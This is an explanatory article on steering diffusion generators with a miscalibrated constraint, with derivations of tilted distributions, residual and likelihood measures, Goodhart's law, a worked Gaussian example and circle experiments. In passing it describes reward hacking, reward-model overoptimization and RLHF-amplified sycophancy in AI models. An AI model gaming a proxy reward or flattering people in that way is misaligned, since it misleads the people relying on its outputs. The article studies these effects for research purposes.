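# Generative models steered by a wrong constraint: what residuals and likelihood reveal

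## Steering a generator, and how to tell whether it went wrong

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones that could have come from the same source. The examples may be photographs, sentences or numerical solutions of a physical equation. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) name two goals for such models, which are to produce samples indistinguishable from real data and to control which samples appear. These goals can conflict. Control is usually a written condition, such as an equation that every sample should satisfy or a score to increase. If the condition is slightly wrong, the samples can meet it and still become less like the real data. Checking the samples against the condition will not expose the problem, because the check uses the same wrong condition.

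### How a diffusion model works

Most of the experiments on this question use diffusion models, whose principle Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, sum up as "noise in, data out". Training starts by spoiling good data. Take a clean sample x₀, say an image stored as a list of pixel values, and add Gaussian noise to every value:

xₜ = x₀ + σₜ·ε

Here ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and σₜ sets the noise level. When σₜ is small the image is almost intact, and at the largest level nothing recognisable remains. A network called the denoiser estimates x₀ from xₜ and the noise level. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared distance between its estimate and the real x₀.

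The denoiser cannot recover the clean sample exactly because, as *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) notes, many different clean samples could have produced the same noisy one when the noise is high. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these candidates, weighted by their probability given xₜ. At high noise, the correct output is therefore usually a blur rather than a plausible sample. Suppose the data consist of only two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common. The ideal denoiser then returns tanh(x/σ²) for a noisy value x. With σ = 3 and x = 0.9, it returns about 0.1, a number that never occurs in the data. With σ = 0.3 and the same x, it returns about 1.0, because so little noise leaves hardly any doubt that the clean value was +1.

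Sampling runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the clean sample, moves slightly towards that estimate, lowers the noise level and repeats. In the simplest deterministic version, lowering the noise level by a tenth moves the sample a tenth of the way to the estimate. Early steps settle the coarse structure and later ones the detail. Tweedie's formula justifies these steps. It shows that the vector from the noisy sample to the ideal estimate, divided by σ², equals the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. The vector therefore points towards more probable samples. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) derives both this deterministic sampler and a random one that adds new noise at each step, and shows that either one reproduces the data distribution given an exact score, a correct starting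 distribution and infinitely fine steps.

Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the velocity that carries a sample along a path from noise to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as regression on known velocity labels. With the usual straight paths, flow matching's noisy samples differ from those of a diffusion model only by a rescaling, so a flow-matching network also yields a denoiser.

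### Ways of steering

In the physical examples, the condition is an equation R(x) = 0. The residual is the size of R(x), which is zero when the sample satisfies the equation and grows with the violation. Physics-informed diffusion models (PIDM), a method from Bastek and colleagues, add the residual of the denoiser's output to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. This is called penalty training. At high noise, the correct output is a blur that need not satisfy the equation, so the penalty pulls the denoiser away from its ideal value even when the equation is right. Yeom-Song, Rissanen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations*.

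Guidance changes the sampling but not the trained network. At each step, the sampler adds a vector to the score that points towards a lower residual or a higher reward. Computing this vector exactly requires an average over all the clean samples that could lie behind the current noisy one, which is infeasible for a realistic model, so practical methods approximate it. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), for example, treats the denoiser's estimate as the only possible clean sample and evaluates the constraint there. Classifier-free guidance, common in text-to-image systems, computes the score with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference.

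The remaining method, fine-tuning on a reward, trains a finished generator further so that its samples score higher. The reward often comes from another network trained to imitate human judgements, and the fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

All of these methods can be set against the same ideal target. Write p(x) for the distribution of the original generator, the base model, and r(x) for the reward. The tilted distribution is

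p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a constraint, the reward is minus the residual, so the factor becomes exp(−λ × residual). The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Let KL(q‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, stand for the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Lu shows that, among all distributions q, the tilted one achieves the best value of

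λ × (average reward under q) − KL(q‖p).

We can prove this by inserting the definition of p_λ, which turns the expression into log Z − KL(q‖p_λ). This is largest when q equals p_λ. The weight λ therefore sets the trade-off between reward and distance from the base model.

Suppose a base model produces two kinds of image equally often, and the reward is 1 for one kind and 0 for the other. With λ = 1, the favoured kind makes up 73% of the tilted distribution, at a divergence of 0.11 nats (natural-logarithm units). With λ = 5, it makes up 99.3%, at 0.65 nats. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large λ becomes. Tilting only changes the proportions of what the base model already produces, so it cannot create a sample to which the base gives zero probability. Lu warns that a large λ risks mode collapse, in which the generator stops producing whole kinds of sample, and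 reward hacking, in which it raises the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

A steered generator can sample from the wrong distribution for two reasons. The constraint or reward may be wrong, which makes the tilted distribution a bad target, or the method may fail to sample from a good target. Classifier-free guidance can fail in the second way even with perfect scores, because, as Lu points out, it produces the right tilt only when the amplification factor is exactly one. An experiment on wrong constraints has to separate these errors, usually by also running the same method with the correct constraint.

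### What it means for a constraint to be wrong

Yeom-Song and colleagues give a formal definition. Let c*(x) equal 1 if a sample satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. The constraint is perfectly specified if

p_data(x)·c*(x) = p_data(x) for every x.

The identity means that discarding every sample that violates c* removes no real data. Scientists seldom have c* itself, so they use an approximation derived from theory and a limited number of observations, and the identity may not hold for it. If the approximation rejects a tenth of the real data, a generator that obeys it perfectly will never produce that tenth and will produce the rest too often. A constraint that admits too much still satisfies the identity. It carries little information, but it doesn't distort the data distribution.

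A miscalibrated flow meter can make a physical constraint wrong. Darcy's law describes slow flow through a porous material, such as groundwater through sand. The equation is ∇·(K∇u) + f = 0, where K is the permeability at each point, u is the pressure, and f is the rate at which fluid enters or leaves. Suppose fluid enters at a rate of 10, but the meter reads 12.5. In a real flow field, the first term equals −10 at the source. The true residual, computed with the correct rate, is therefore zero, while the proxy residual, computed with the meter's reading, is 2.5. If a generator is steered until the proxy residual vanishes, the first term becomes −12.5, and the samples violate the correct equation by 2.5. Someone who trusts the meter would miss this error because they can check the samples only against the proxy residual.

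No real flow field satisfies the wrong equation exactly in this case, so multiplying the data distribution by a hard constraint would leave no fields to sample. The soft factor exp(−λ × residual) still defines a target distribution. As λ grows, that distribution narrows to the fields the base model can generate that come closest to a rate of 12.5.

Steering with the wrong equation can still help at first. Suppose the true inflow is 10, the wrong equation steers towards 12.5, and a poorly trained generator starts with fields that correspond to an inflow of 4. As steering raises the inflow to 10, the true error falls from 6 to zero. Beyond that point, the proxy residual keeps falling while the true error climbs to 2.5. This later stage is over-optimisation, because further gains on the proxy make the true result worse. Whether a given steering strength helps or harms therefore depends on how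 good the generator was before steering and how large the error in the constraint is.

Meters are only one source of error. Darcy's law itself assumes steady flow without turbulence, and a real aquifer or filter may not oblige.

### Residuals, likelihood and distance

The natural remedy for a misleading proxy residual is the true residual, but only someone who knows the correct constraint can compute it, which is why the error is introduced on purpose. Even the true residual misses some failures, because it is computed separately for each sample. A generator that returns the same flawless flow field a thousand times has a true residual of zero, even though it has lost nearly all the variation in the data. Detecting that loss requires comparing whole distributions.

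One such comparison uses held-out likelihood. The experimenter sets aside real data that the model wasn't trained on and computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p_model(x) over those data. For a diffusion model, this involves tracking how probability density changes along the deterministic sampler. Lower NLL is better. Lai and colleagues show that NLL equals KL(p_data‖p_model) plus a constant that depends only on the data. The constant cancels when two models are compared on the same data, so the difference in their NLLs has a clear meaning. A single NLL value is harder to interpret, and it can be negative because a probability density can exceed one. NLL penalises a model for giving almost no probability to regions where real samples occur, since −log p_model(x) grows without limit as p_model(x) approaches zero.

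Drift from the base model is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), where q is the steered generator and p the base. It is averaged over the steered generator's own samples, so it penalises samples that the base would rarely or never produce. Comparing with the data distribution directly would be better, but *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) notes that nobody can optimise this reverse divergence directly without access to the data distribution. In practice there are only samples from that distribution, so the base model takes its place. Drift therefore measures how far the steered generator has moved from the base, not whether it has got worse, since a generator that corrects a fault in the base also drifts.

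The following example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the real data are single numbers in two equal clusters, bell curves with standard deviation 1 centred at −5 and +5, and the base model reproduces them perfectly. One steered generator keeps only the left cluster. Another keeps both but sends a tenth of its samples to a third cluster at +15, where there are no real data.

| Steered generator | Rise in held-out NLL (nats) | Drift from base (nats) | Wasserstein-1 distance |
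|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the left cluster | 24.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Keeps both, 10% of samples stray | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The generator that lost half of the data has a far worse NLL than the straying generator, but a far better drift. NLL averages over the real data, half of which now fall ten standard deviations from anything the one-cluster generator produces, and each of those points adds heavily to the average. Drift averages only over what the generator still produces, so the lost cluster never enters it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models for diversity, describes such a collapse as free of penalty. Strictly, the collapse raises the drift to log 2, since every surviving sample has become twice as probable as before, but the drift stays at log 2 however far away the lost cluster was. Under the straying generator, real data are only a tenth less probable, which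 barely affects the NLL, but each stray sample is extremely improbable under the base, which makes the drift large.

This asymmetry matters for steering because the trade-off behind the tilted distribution penalises drift. Fine-tuning with such a penalty strongly discourages strange samples but only weakly discourages lost variety. The same tendency appears when a model is too simple for its data. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyses fitting a single bell curve to separate clusters. Minimising KL(p_data‖p_model) centres the curve on the overall mean and gives it the total variance. For the clusters above, this puts the peak at zero, where there are practically no data. Minimising the reversed divergence fits the curve to one cluster and ignores the other. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) uses "precision" for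 the ability to generate plausible samples and "recall" for the ability to generate every kind of sample in the data.

A good NLL doesn't guarantee good samples either. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) take an excellent image model and replace 99% of its output with white noise. The log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats. Differences between models can run into the thousands of nats even on colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the NLL would hardly change even though almost every sample is now noise. Conversely, a table of stored training images gives beautiful samples but a terrible likelihood on new images. An unchanged NLL therefore rules out a wholesale loss of real data in a steered generator, but gives little information about how many bad samples it now produces. The residual can provide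 part of that information if it is computed from the true constraint.

Two further measures work directly on samples. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of samples within each of two sets with their similarity across the sets. Wasserstein distance is especially useful when two distributions do not overlap, as happens if a generator obeys a wrong equation exactly. Lu gives the simplest case, in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point and the two points are a tiny distance ε apart. Their KL divergence is infinite in both directions, while their Wasserstein distance is ε. An engineer may need to know that the distributions share no samples, which KL divergence detects, or that the error is small, which Wasserstein distance measures.

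### Goodhart's law

Economists described the general problem long before anyone steered a generator. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the version most people quote, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularized.

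*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for favourable noise; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads into a region where the old relationship fails, as when wind speeds exceed what a gauge can register. The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which answer length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer raises its score without improving it. The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims, like the people in colonial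 India who, according to a much-repeated story, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The miscalibrated meter is closest to the extremal variant, because its reading is a useful guide while the samples are far from the truth but fails near the optimum.

How bad the failure becomes depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values, not only on the average size of the error. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, review mathematical results that compare the frequency of extreme gaps with that of extreme values of the goal itself. If large gaps are rarer than large successes, harder optimisation continues to help. As large gaps become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues also argue, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that the harmful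 case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences leave so many dimensions in which a gap can grow. They concede that nobody can locate the breaking point for such systems in advance. An experimenter who plants an error in a constraint is better placed to locate it, because they can calculate both the goal and the gap.

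## A case worked by hand: a bell curve pulled towards the wrong point

Suppose every real sample is the number 0. A poorly trained generator has learned the right centre but spreads its output too widely, following N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true constraint is x = 0, but the person steering the generator believes it is x = δ. Every residual and likelihood can be calculated exactly by hand, so no training or sampling error affects the results.

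### The steered distribution

Take the residual to be the squared violation, which is (x−δ)² for the proxy constraint and x² for the true one. With half the proxy residual as the penalty, the tilted distribution is

q_λ(x) ∝ exp(−x²/2) · exp(−λ(x−δ)²/2).

The exponents add up to another quadratic in x. Completing the square gives −(1+λ)(x − λδ/(1+λ))²/2 plus a constant, so the result is again a bell curve, with

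mean = λδ/(1+λ) and variance u = 1/(1+λ).

Because λ/(1+λ) equals 1−u, the mean can also be written (1−u)δ. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for a base curve with any mean and variance.

Steering therefore narrows the curve and moves it. Up to a constant, the tilting factor splits into exp(−λx²/2), which the correct constraint would also give, and exp(λδx), a push towards δ that comes entirely from the error. Gans (2026) makes a similar split for language models in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, which adds its own tilt. In the bell curve, increasing λ strengthens both the useful narrowing and the harmful push.

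### Residuals and likelihood

The average squared distance from any point is the variance plus the squared distance between that point and the mean. The mean lies uδ short of the wrong target and (1−u)δ away from the real data, which gives

average proxy residual = u + u²δ²

average true residual = u + (1−u)²δ².

The held-out NLL is −log q_λ(0), since all the real data sit at 0:

NLL = ½ log(2πu) + (1−u)²δ²/(2u).

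Drift from the base model equals half of (true residual − 1 − log u). For δ = 1, the four measures behave as follows.

| λ | Proxy residual | True residual | NLL of the data (nats) | Drift from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 47.6 | 2.3 |

The proxy residual improves almost two-hundredfold. The true residual improves by a quarter and then returns almost to its starting value. The NLL also improves a little at first, but by λ = 99 it is 47 nats worse than without steering.

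Repeating the calculation with the correct constraint (δ = 0) shows which measures could have exposed the error. At λ = 99, the proxy residual would be 0.0100 instead of 0.0101, a difference nobody would notice. Drift would be 1.8 nats instead of 2.3. The true residual would be 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the NLL −1.4 instead of 47.6.

The NLL rises so sharply because it measures distance in units of the curve's width. At λ = 99, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the mean is 0.99, so the real data lie almost ten standard deviations from it. The unsteered generator has nearly the same true residual, but its curve is wide and centred on the data.

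### Harmless and harmful errors

Whether the true residual ever turns upward depends on δ. Its derivative with respect to u is 1 − 2(1−u)δ². At λ = 0, where u = 1, the derivative is positive, and since u shrinks as λ grows, weak steering always lowers the true residual here. The derivative reaches zero when 1−u = 1/(2δ²). A positive u allows this only if δ² exceeds ½, and the turning point is then

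λ = 1/(2δ² − 1),

where the true residual equals 1 − 1/(4δ²). For δ = 1, that is 0.75 at λ = 1, as in the table.

If δ² is ½ or less (an error of up to about 0.71 base standard deviations), stronger steering keeps lowering the true residual, which approaches δ². If δ² is between ½ and 1, the true residual falls to a minimum and then rises as steering gets stronger, but it stays below its starting value of 1. If δ² exceeds 1, the steered generator has a higher true residual than the unsteered one once λ exceeds 1/(δ² − 1). With δ = 2, this happens above λ = ⅓, and the true residual eventually approaches 4.

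These thresholds depend on the base generator's standard deviation. If it is s instead of 1, the same formulas hold with δ/s in place of δ and λs² in place of λ, and the residuals are multiplied by s². A slightly wrong constraint can therefore improve a good generator less, and harm it more, than a poor one. An error of 0.5 is harmless when s = 1, but when s = 0.25, the true residual starts at 0.0625, falls no lower than about 0.059, and ends at 0.25, four times its starting value.

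The NLL is stricter than the true residual. Setting its derivative to zero gives

u + u²δ² = δ²,

which has a solution with u between 0 and 1 for every δ above zero. For δ = 1, the best λ is 0.62, with an NLL of 0.80 nats. For δ = 0.5, it is 3.2. Beyond that point, the two measures disagree about the smaller error. Between λ = 9 and λ = 99, the true residual falls from 0.30 to 0.26 while the NLL climbs from 0.78 to 10.9 nats.

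Both numbers are right. Steering brings the samples closer to 0 on average, but they cluster around 0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the generator gives almost no probability to 0, the only value that occurs. The steering helps someone who needs a single estimate near the truth, but someone using the generator to judge which values are possible would practically rule out 0.

### The covariance rule

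The turning points follow from a rule that holds for any base distribution p and any penalty c(x), provided the averages exist. Write the average of some quantity f under the tilted distribution as N/Z, where N is the base average of f·exp(−λc) and Z is the base average of exp(−λc). Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of −c in both. Dividing by Z then turns base averages into averages under the current tilted distribution, so N′/Z = −avg(f·c) and Z′/Z = −avg(c). The quotient rule gives

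d/dλ avg(f) = −avg(f·c) + avg(f)·avg(c) = −Cov_λ(f, c).

The covariance is positive when f and the penalty c tend to be large on the same samples. In that case, the average of f falls as steering gets stronger, but it rises if f tends to be large where the penalty is small.

If f is the penalty itself, the right-hand side is the negative of a variance, so it is never positive. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves the equivalent statement for rewards. Exact tilting therefore cannot increase the average penalty, however wrong the constraint is.

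The true residual reaches its turning point where its covariance with the penalty changes sign. For the bell curve, this covariance is u²(1 − 2(1−u)δ²). It starts positive because the samples are widely scattered, so those far from δ are mostly far from 0 too. Once the samples gather between 0 and δ, moving closer to one means moving away from the other, and the covariance can become negative. For δ = 1, the sign changes when the mean is halfway between 0 and δ.

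Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calls this well-known rule the standard covariance identity and uses it to state when a proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply it to a method that draws several answers from a language model and picks one at random, favouring high proxy scores. The method's best setting is where the true reward and the proxy have zero covariance. Their tuning procedure searches for that point, but it needs true scores for a calibration set, which may be expensive. The procedure guards against the true reward rising and then falling, a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in language models.

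A related formula gives the whole change from no steering to strength λ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) both show that the change in a quantity's average equals the covariance, under the base generator, between that quantity and the normalised tilting weight. An experimenter could therefore forecast the effect of steering from unsteered samples and their true scores. At large λ, the forecast would be unreliable because a handful of samples would carry nearly all the weight.

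The same algebra gives a rule for likelihood. The NLL of a real sample x is −log p(x) + λc(x) + log Z. Averaging over the real data and differentiating gives

d/dλ NLL = (average penalty of the real data) − (average penalty of the generated samples).

Steering improves the likelihood as long as the generated samples violate the proxy constraint more than real data do. The likelihood peaks at the λ where the two violations match, and further steering lowers it. It has no second peak, because the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood in λ is a variance and so is never negative. With δ = 1, real data have a proxy residual of 1, and the samples reach that value at λ = 0.62.

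If generated samples satisfy the imposed constraint better than held-out real data do, exact tilting is already stronger than the level that gives the best likelihood. This test doesn't require knowing the true constraint.

### How the damage grows

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares tilting with a true reward and tilting with an approximate one at the same strength. It imagines changing the first reward gradually into the second and shows that the KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is a weighted integral of the error's variance along the way. In the bell curve, that variance is λ²δ²u throughout, and the divergence comes to

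λ²δ²/(2(1+λ)).

For δ = 1 and λ = 99, the divergence is 49.0 nats, exactly the gap in NLL between the wrong constraint and the correct one. When steering is weak, the divergence grows with λ², in line with a general result from Sargood and colleagues. The true residual at first improves in proportion to λ, which is why a little steering with a wrong constraint can help.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same interpolation to track the average true reward. Its rate of change is again a covariance, this time with the error in the reward. For the bell curve, the error in the constraint adds (1−u)²δ² to the true residual, so halving the error quarters the amount added.

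Some studies of Goodhart's law distinguish harmless from harmful errors by selecting the highest-scoring samples instead of tilting. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They tell the two apart by the correlation between goal and proxy among the top scorers. For the bell curve, this criterion gives the same threshold as tilting. Among the samples closest to δ, the covariance of the two residuals has the sign of 1 − 2δ², so it is negative when δ² exceeds ½.

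In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace their strong cases to errors with heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. They find that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between the two fades to zero. They call this outcome benign. The bell curve here has no heavy tails either, yet a large δ does harm. Their goal has no upper limit, whereas here the goal is highest at one point and the proxy is highest at another. Heavy tails are therefore not the only thing to check for.

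### What the example leaves out

Training a real generator network with a penalty doesn't produce the tilted distribution. Yeom-Song and colleagues derive the denoiser that minimises the penalised loss, which is the ideal estimate shifted until the pull of the data balances the pull of the constraint. If all the training data sit at 0, that denoiser returns λδ/(1+λ) at every noise level, so every sample lands at that point. The point is the mean of the tilted curve, but the samples have no spread, and the NLL is infinite. Exact tilting of a perfectly trained generator would do no harm here, because tilting only reweights what the generator already produces, and this one produces only 0.

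Images and flow fields also have thousands of values. Suppose a sample has 100 independent coordinates and the constraint has the wrong target for only one of them. The total true residual is then 100u + (1−u)²δ², which turns upward only if δ² exceeds 50. If the target is wrong by seven standard deviations, the total still falls steadily from 100 towards 49 and gives no sign of the error. The NLL would still be lowest at a λ of about 1.4. In a physical field the coordinates are not independent, and one wrong coefficient can affect all of them at once.

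The example assumes perfect sampling, whereas practical guidance relies on approximations. Plain DPS evaluates the penalty only at the denoiser's estimate. For the bell curve, this exaggerates the pull by a factor of 1 + λσ²/(1+σ²), which approaches 1+λ at high noise. Even with the correct constraint and infinitely fine steps, the samples would have a variance of e^(−λ) instead of 1/(1+λ), or about 0.0001 instead of 0.1 at λ = 9.

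## Samples on a circle whose shape the constraint gets wrong

The bell curve example needed no neural network. To find out what a wrong constraint does during training, Yeom-Song and colleagues chose data nearly as simple, points in the plane spread around a circle of radius 1. They trained diffusion models on this circle and on two deformed versions of it, but the constraint always required the original circle. Because the data are two-dimensional, a plot of the samples shows which parts of the shape a steered generator has lost.

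### The training penalty

Both the circle and the penalty come from Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*. They derive the penalty by treating the constraint as an imaginary measurement. Suppose an instrument measures the residual R of a sample and shows zero, with a Gaussian error of variance s². The negative log-probability of that reading is |R|²/(2s²) plus a constant. Adding this term to the denoising loss gives the PIDM training objective, which is the average over training data and noise levels of

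wₜ·|x₀ − D(xₜ)|² + |R(x*)|²/(2sₜ²).

Here D(xₜ) is the denoiser's estimate of the clean sample, wₜ is the ordinary weight of each noise level, and x* stands in for the finished sample. The variance sₜ² equals the variance of the noise that the random sampler adds at step t, divided by a constant c. That noise shrinks as sampling proceeds, so the penalty is light at high noise and heavy at low noise. A larger c makes the penalty heavier at every noise level.

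The stand-in is necessary because producing a finished sample takes many passes through the network, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. Bastek and colleagues try two versions. In mean estimation, x* is D(xₜ). In sample estimation, x* comes from a shortened sampling run of two steps. On a fluid-flow problem, mean estimation lengthened training by about 23% and sample estimation by about 69%, yet mean estimation reached the lower residual. Yeom-Song and colleagues also analyse mean estimation.

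### How far the ideal output moves

Take one noisy sample xₜ. Write m for the conditional mean, which is the average of all the clean samples that could lie behind xₜ, and y for the denoiser's output. The expected squared error of y is |y − m|² plus the scatter of the clean samples around m, and no choice of y can change that scatter. With mean estimation, training therefore minimises

|y − m|² + λ·R(y)²

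where λ is the ratio of the two weights at this noise level. Setting the gradient to zero and dividing by two gives

y = m − λ·R(y)·∇R(y).

Yeom-Song and colleagues state this result as a proposition. The ideal output without the penalty is m, which Tweedie's formula converts into the score that the sampler needs. Unless the residual or its gradient is zero at m, the penalty moves the output away from m, and the formula no longer yields the score. A second proposition shows that the denoising loss then rises by exactly the squared shift, |y − m|², because the scatter is the same with or without the penalty.

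The residual R(y) = |y| − 1 makes the arithmetic easy. It measures how far y lies outside the unit circle, and its gradient is a vector of length one pointing straight outwards. The output therefore moves along the ray from the centre through m, and its distance from the centre becomes

(|m| + λ)/(1 + λ).

If m lies at radius 0.2 and λ is 1, the output moves to radius 0.6. The clean points lie at distance 1 from the centre, so their scatter around m is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Before the move, the denoising loss is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.60. Afterwards, the loss is 1.12 and the penalty is 0.16, for a total of 1.28. The objective improves by 0.32 even though the denoising loss rises by 0.16, the square of the 0.4 shift. With λ = 9, the output would move to 0.92. Yeom-Song and colleagues use the residual c·(|y| − 1)² in their experiment, which changes the strength of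 the pull but not its direction.

### Why even the correct circle causes a shift

The constraint in that calculation was correct. All the clean points lay on the unit circle, as the constraint requires, but their average did not, because the average of any set of different points on a circle lies inside the circle. For example, the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre.

For this dataset we can calculate the conditional mean exactly, because the probability of each clean point given xₜ depends only on its angle from xₜ and the ratio |xₜ|/σ². When the noise level σ is 3, the conditional mean for a noisy point at distance 3.7 from the centre is at a radius of about 0.2. When σ is 0.1, the conditional mean for a noisy point on the circle is at a radius of 0.995. The pull of a correct constraint is therefore large early in sampling and almost disappears by the end.

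This problem is called Jensen's gap. *Physics vs Distributions* (2025) defines it as the difference that generally arises between the average of a nonlinear function over a random quantity and the function's value at that quantity's average. On the circle, every clean point has a residual of zero, so the average residual is also zero, but the residual of the average point is −0.8 in the example above. A linear constraint has no such gap, because the average of points on a straight line also lies on that line.

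One way to reduce the damage is to penalise less at high noise, where the gap is largest, as the PIDM weighting does. The other is to compute the residual on something closer to a finished sample. *Physics vs Distributions* runs the generator forward through several steps during training for this reason, and sample estimation serves the same purpose with less computation. Bastek and colleagues prove that in the ideal case, where x* comes from running the sampler all the way from xₜ and every real sample satisfies the constraint, the best possible denoiser under the penalised objective still reproduces the data distribution.

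A wrong constraint violates the second condition of that proof. Suppose some real points lie at radius 0.6. As the noise falls to zero, the conditional mean near such a point approaches the point itself, so Jensen's gap vanishes. The penalty still moves the output from 0.6 to 0.8 when λ is 1, and to 0.96 when λ is 9. Computing the residual on finished samples would not help, because faithful samples violate the constraint too. The PIDM weighting concentrates the penalty at low noise, which is sensible for a correct constraint but makes the error worse here, because the low-noise steps determine a sample's final position.

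### The dent and the flattened arc

For each shape, Yeom-Song and colleagues trained small three-layer networks. The dataset for the full circle contained 10,000 points, and they trained on it for 1,000 epochs.

The first deformed shape has a smooth dent at the top, up to 0.4 deep. If the points' angles are evenly spread, about 18% of the points lie more than 0.1 inside the unit circle, according to the formula for the curve. The average distance from the unit circle over the whole shape is 0.053.

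The second has one arc flattened to a line. Every point whose angle from the positive x-axis is less than α keeps its height but moves sideways to the vertical line x = cos α. At α = 0, nothing changes. At α = π/2, the whole right half of the circle, which holds half of the data, has collapsed onto the vertical diameter. The angle α therefore sets the misspecification level, but the two are not proportional. Doubling α from π/4 to π/2 makes the average distance from the unit circle about four times as large, from about 0.045 to 0.18.

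Points that lie exactly on a curve have no finite density in the plane, so the NLL is a poor measure for these data. Yeom-Song and colleagues instead report Wasserstein-1 distances between generated and real points. The table gives these distances in thousandths for the unsteered model, PIDM and softly constrained denoisers (SCD). An SCD receives the constraint's gradient as an input and learns from the data how closely to follow it.

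| Method | Unit circle | Dent | Flattened arc (α = π/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.91 | 7.53 | 3.34 |
| PIDM | 4.04 | 6.65 | 33.75 |
| SCD | 2.16 | 5.6 | 2.42 |

Each value is an average over 100 estimates, with 1,000 samples from each method. On the unit circle, where the constraint is correct, PIDM and the unsteered model differ by less than the two-standard-deviation spread of about 0.2, so the constraint gave PIDM no measurable advantage.

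On the flattened arc, PIDM's distance is ten times that of the unsteered model, and the gap is far larger than the spread of the estimates (±3.37 for PIDM). SCD had the smallest distance of the three, even though it received the same wrong constraint as PIDM.

On the dent, both methods that used the wrong constraint still came closer to the data than the unsteered model did. The evidence is stronger for SCD (5.6 ± 0.44, against 7.53 ± 0.46 for the unsteered model). PIDM's estimates vary so much (6.65 ± 1.44) that its advantage may be chance. These spreads come from repeated sampling, not repeated training, so they don't include variation between training runs.

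The unsteered model's results suggest one reason the wrong constraint did less harm on the dent than on the circle. The model's distance was almost twice as large on the dent, which left more room for improvement. On the bell curve, too, a wrong target helped a poor generator more than a good one. The constraint is also correct or nearly correct for most of the dented shape.

### Where the missing points went

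The plots show a more specific failure than the distances do. Yeom-Song and colleagues report that PIDM could not place samples in the dent, and that on the flattened shape it placed none on the line. All its samples lay on the part that coincides with the unit circle, which should hold only half of them at α = π/2. PIDM therefore came close to imposing a hard constraint and missed half the data, yet a proxy residual computed on these samples would be very low.

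The distance reported for the flattened arc doesn't quite fit this description. Half of the data lie on the line, at an average distance of 0.36 from the nearest point of the unit circle. If a generator left the line empty and put everything on the circle, the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance would be at least 0.18, or 180 in the table's units, but the reported value is 33.75. For the dent, the minimum is 53 and the reported value is 6.65. Yeom-Song and colleagues do not state how they calculated the distance, and they may have used a variant with a different scale. The values can still rank the methods within the table, but they are not a reliable measure of the average distance by which the samples are misplaced.

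Yeom-Song and colleagues also varied α. As the flattened part grew, the distances of the unsteered model and SCD stayed roughly level, while PIDM's rose steadily, with no threshold below which it was unaffected. PIDM did slightly worse than the unsteered model even at α = 0, where the constraint is correct. They suggest this may be because its samples were unevenly spread along the circle.

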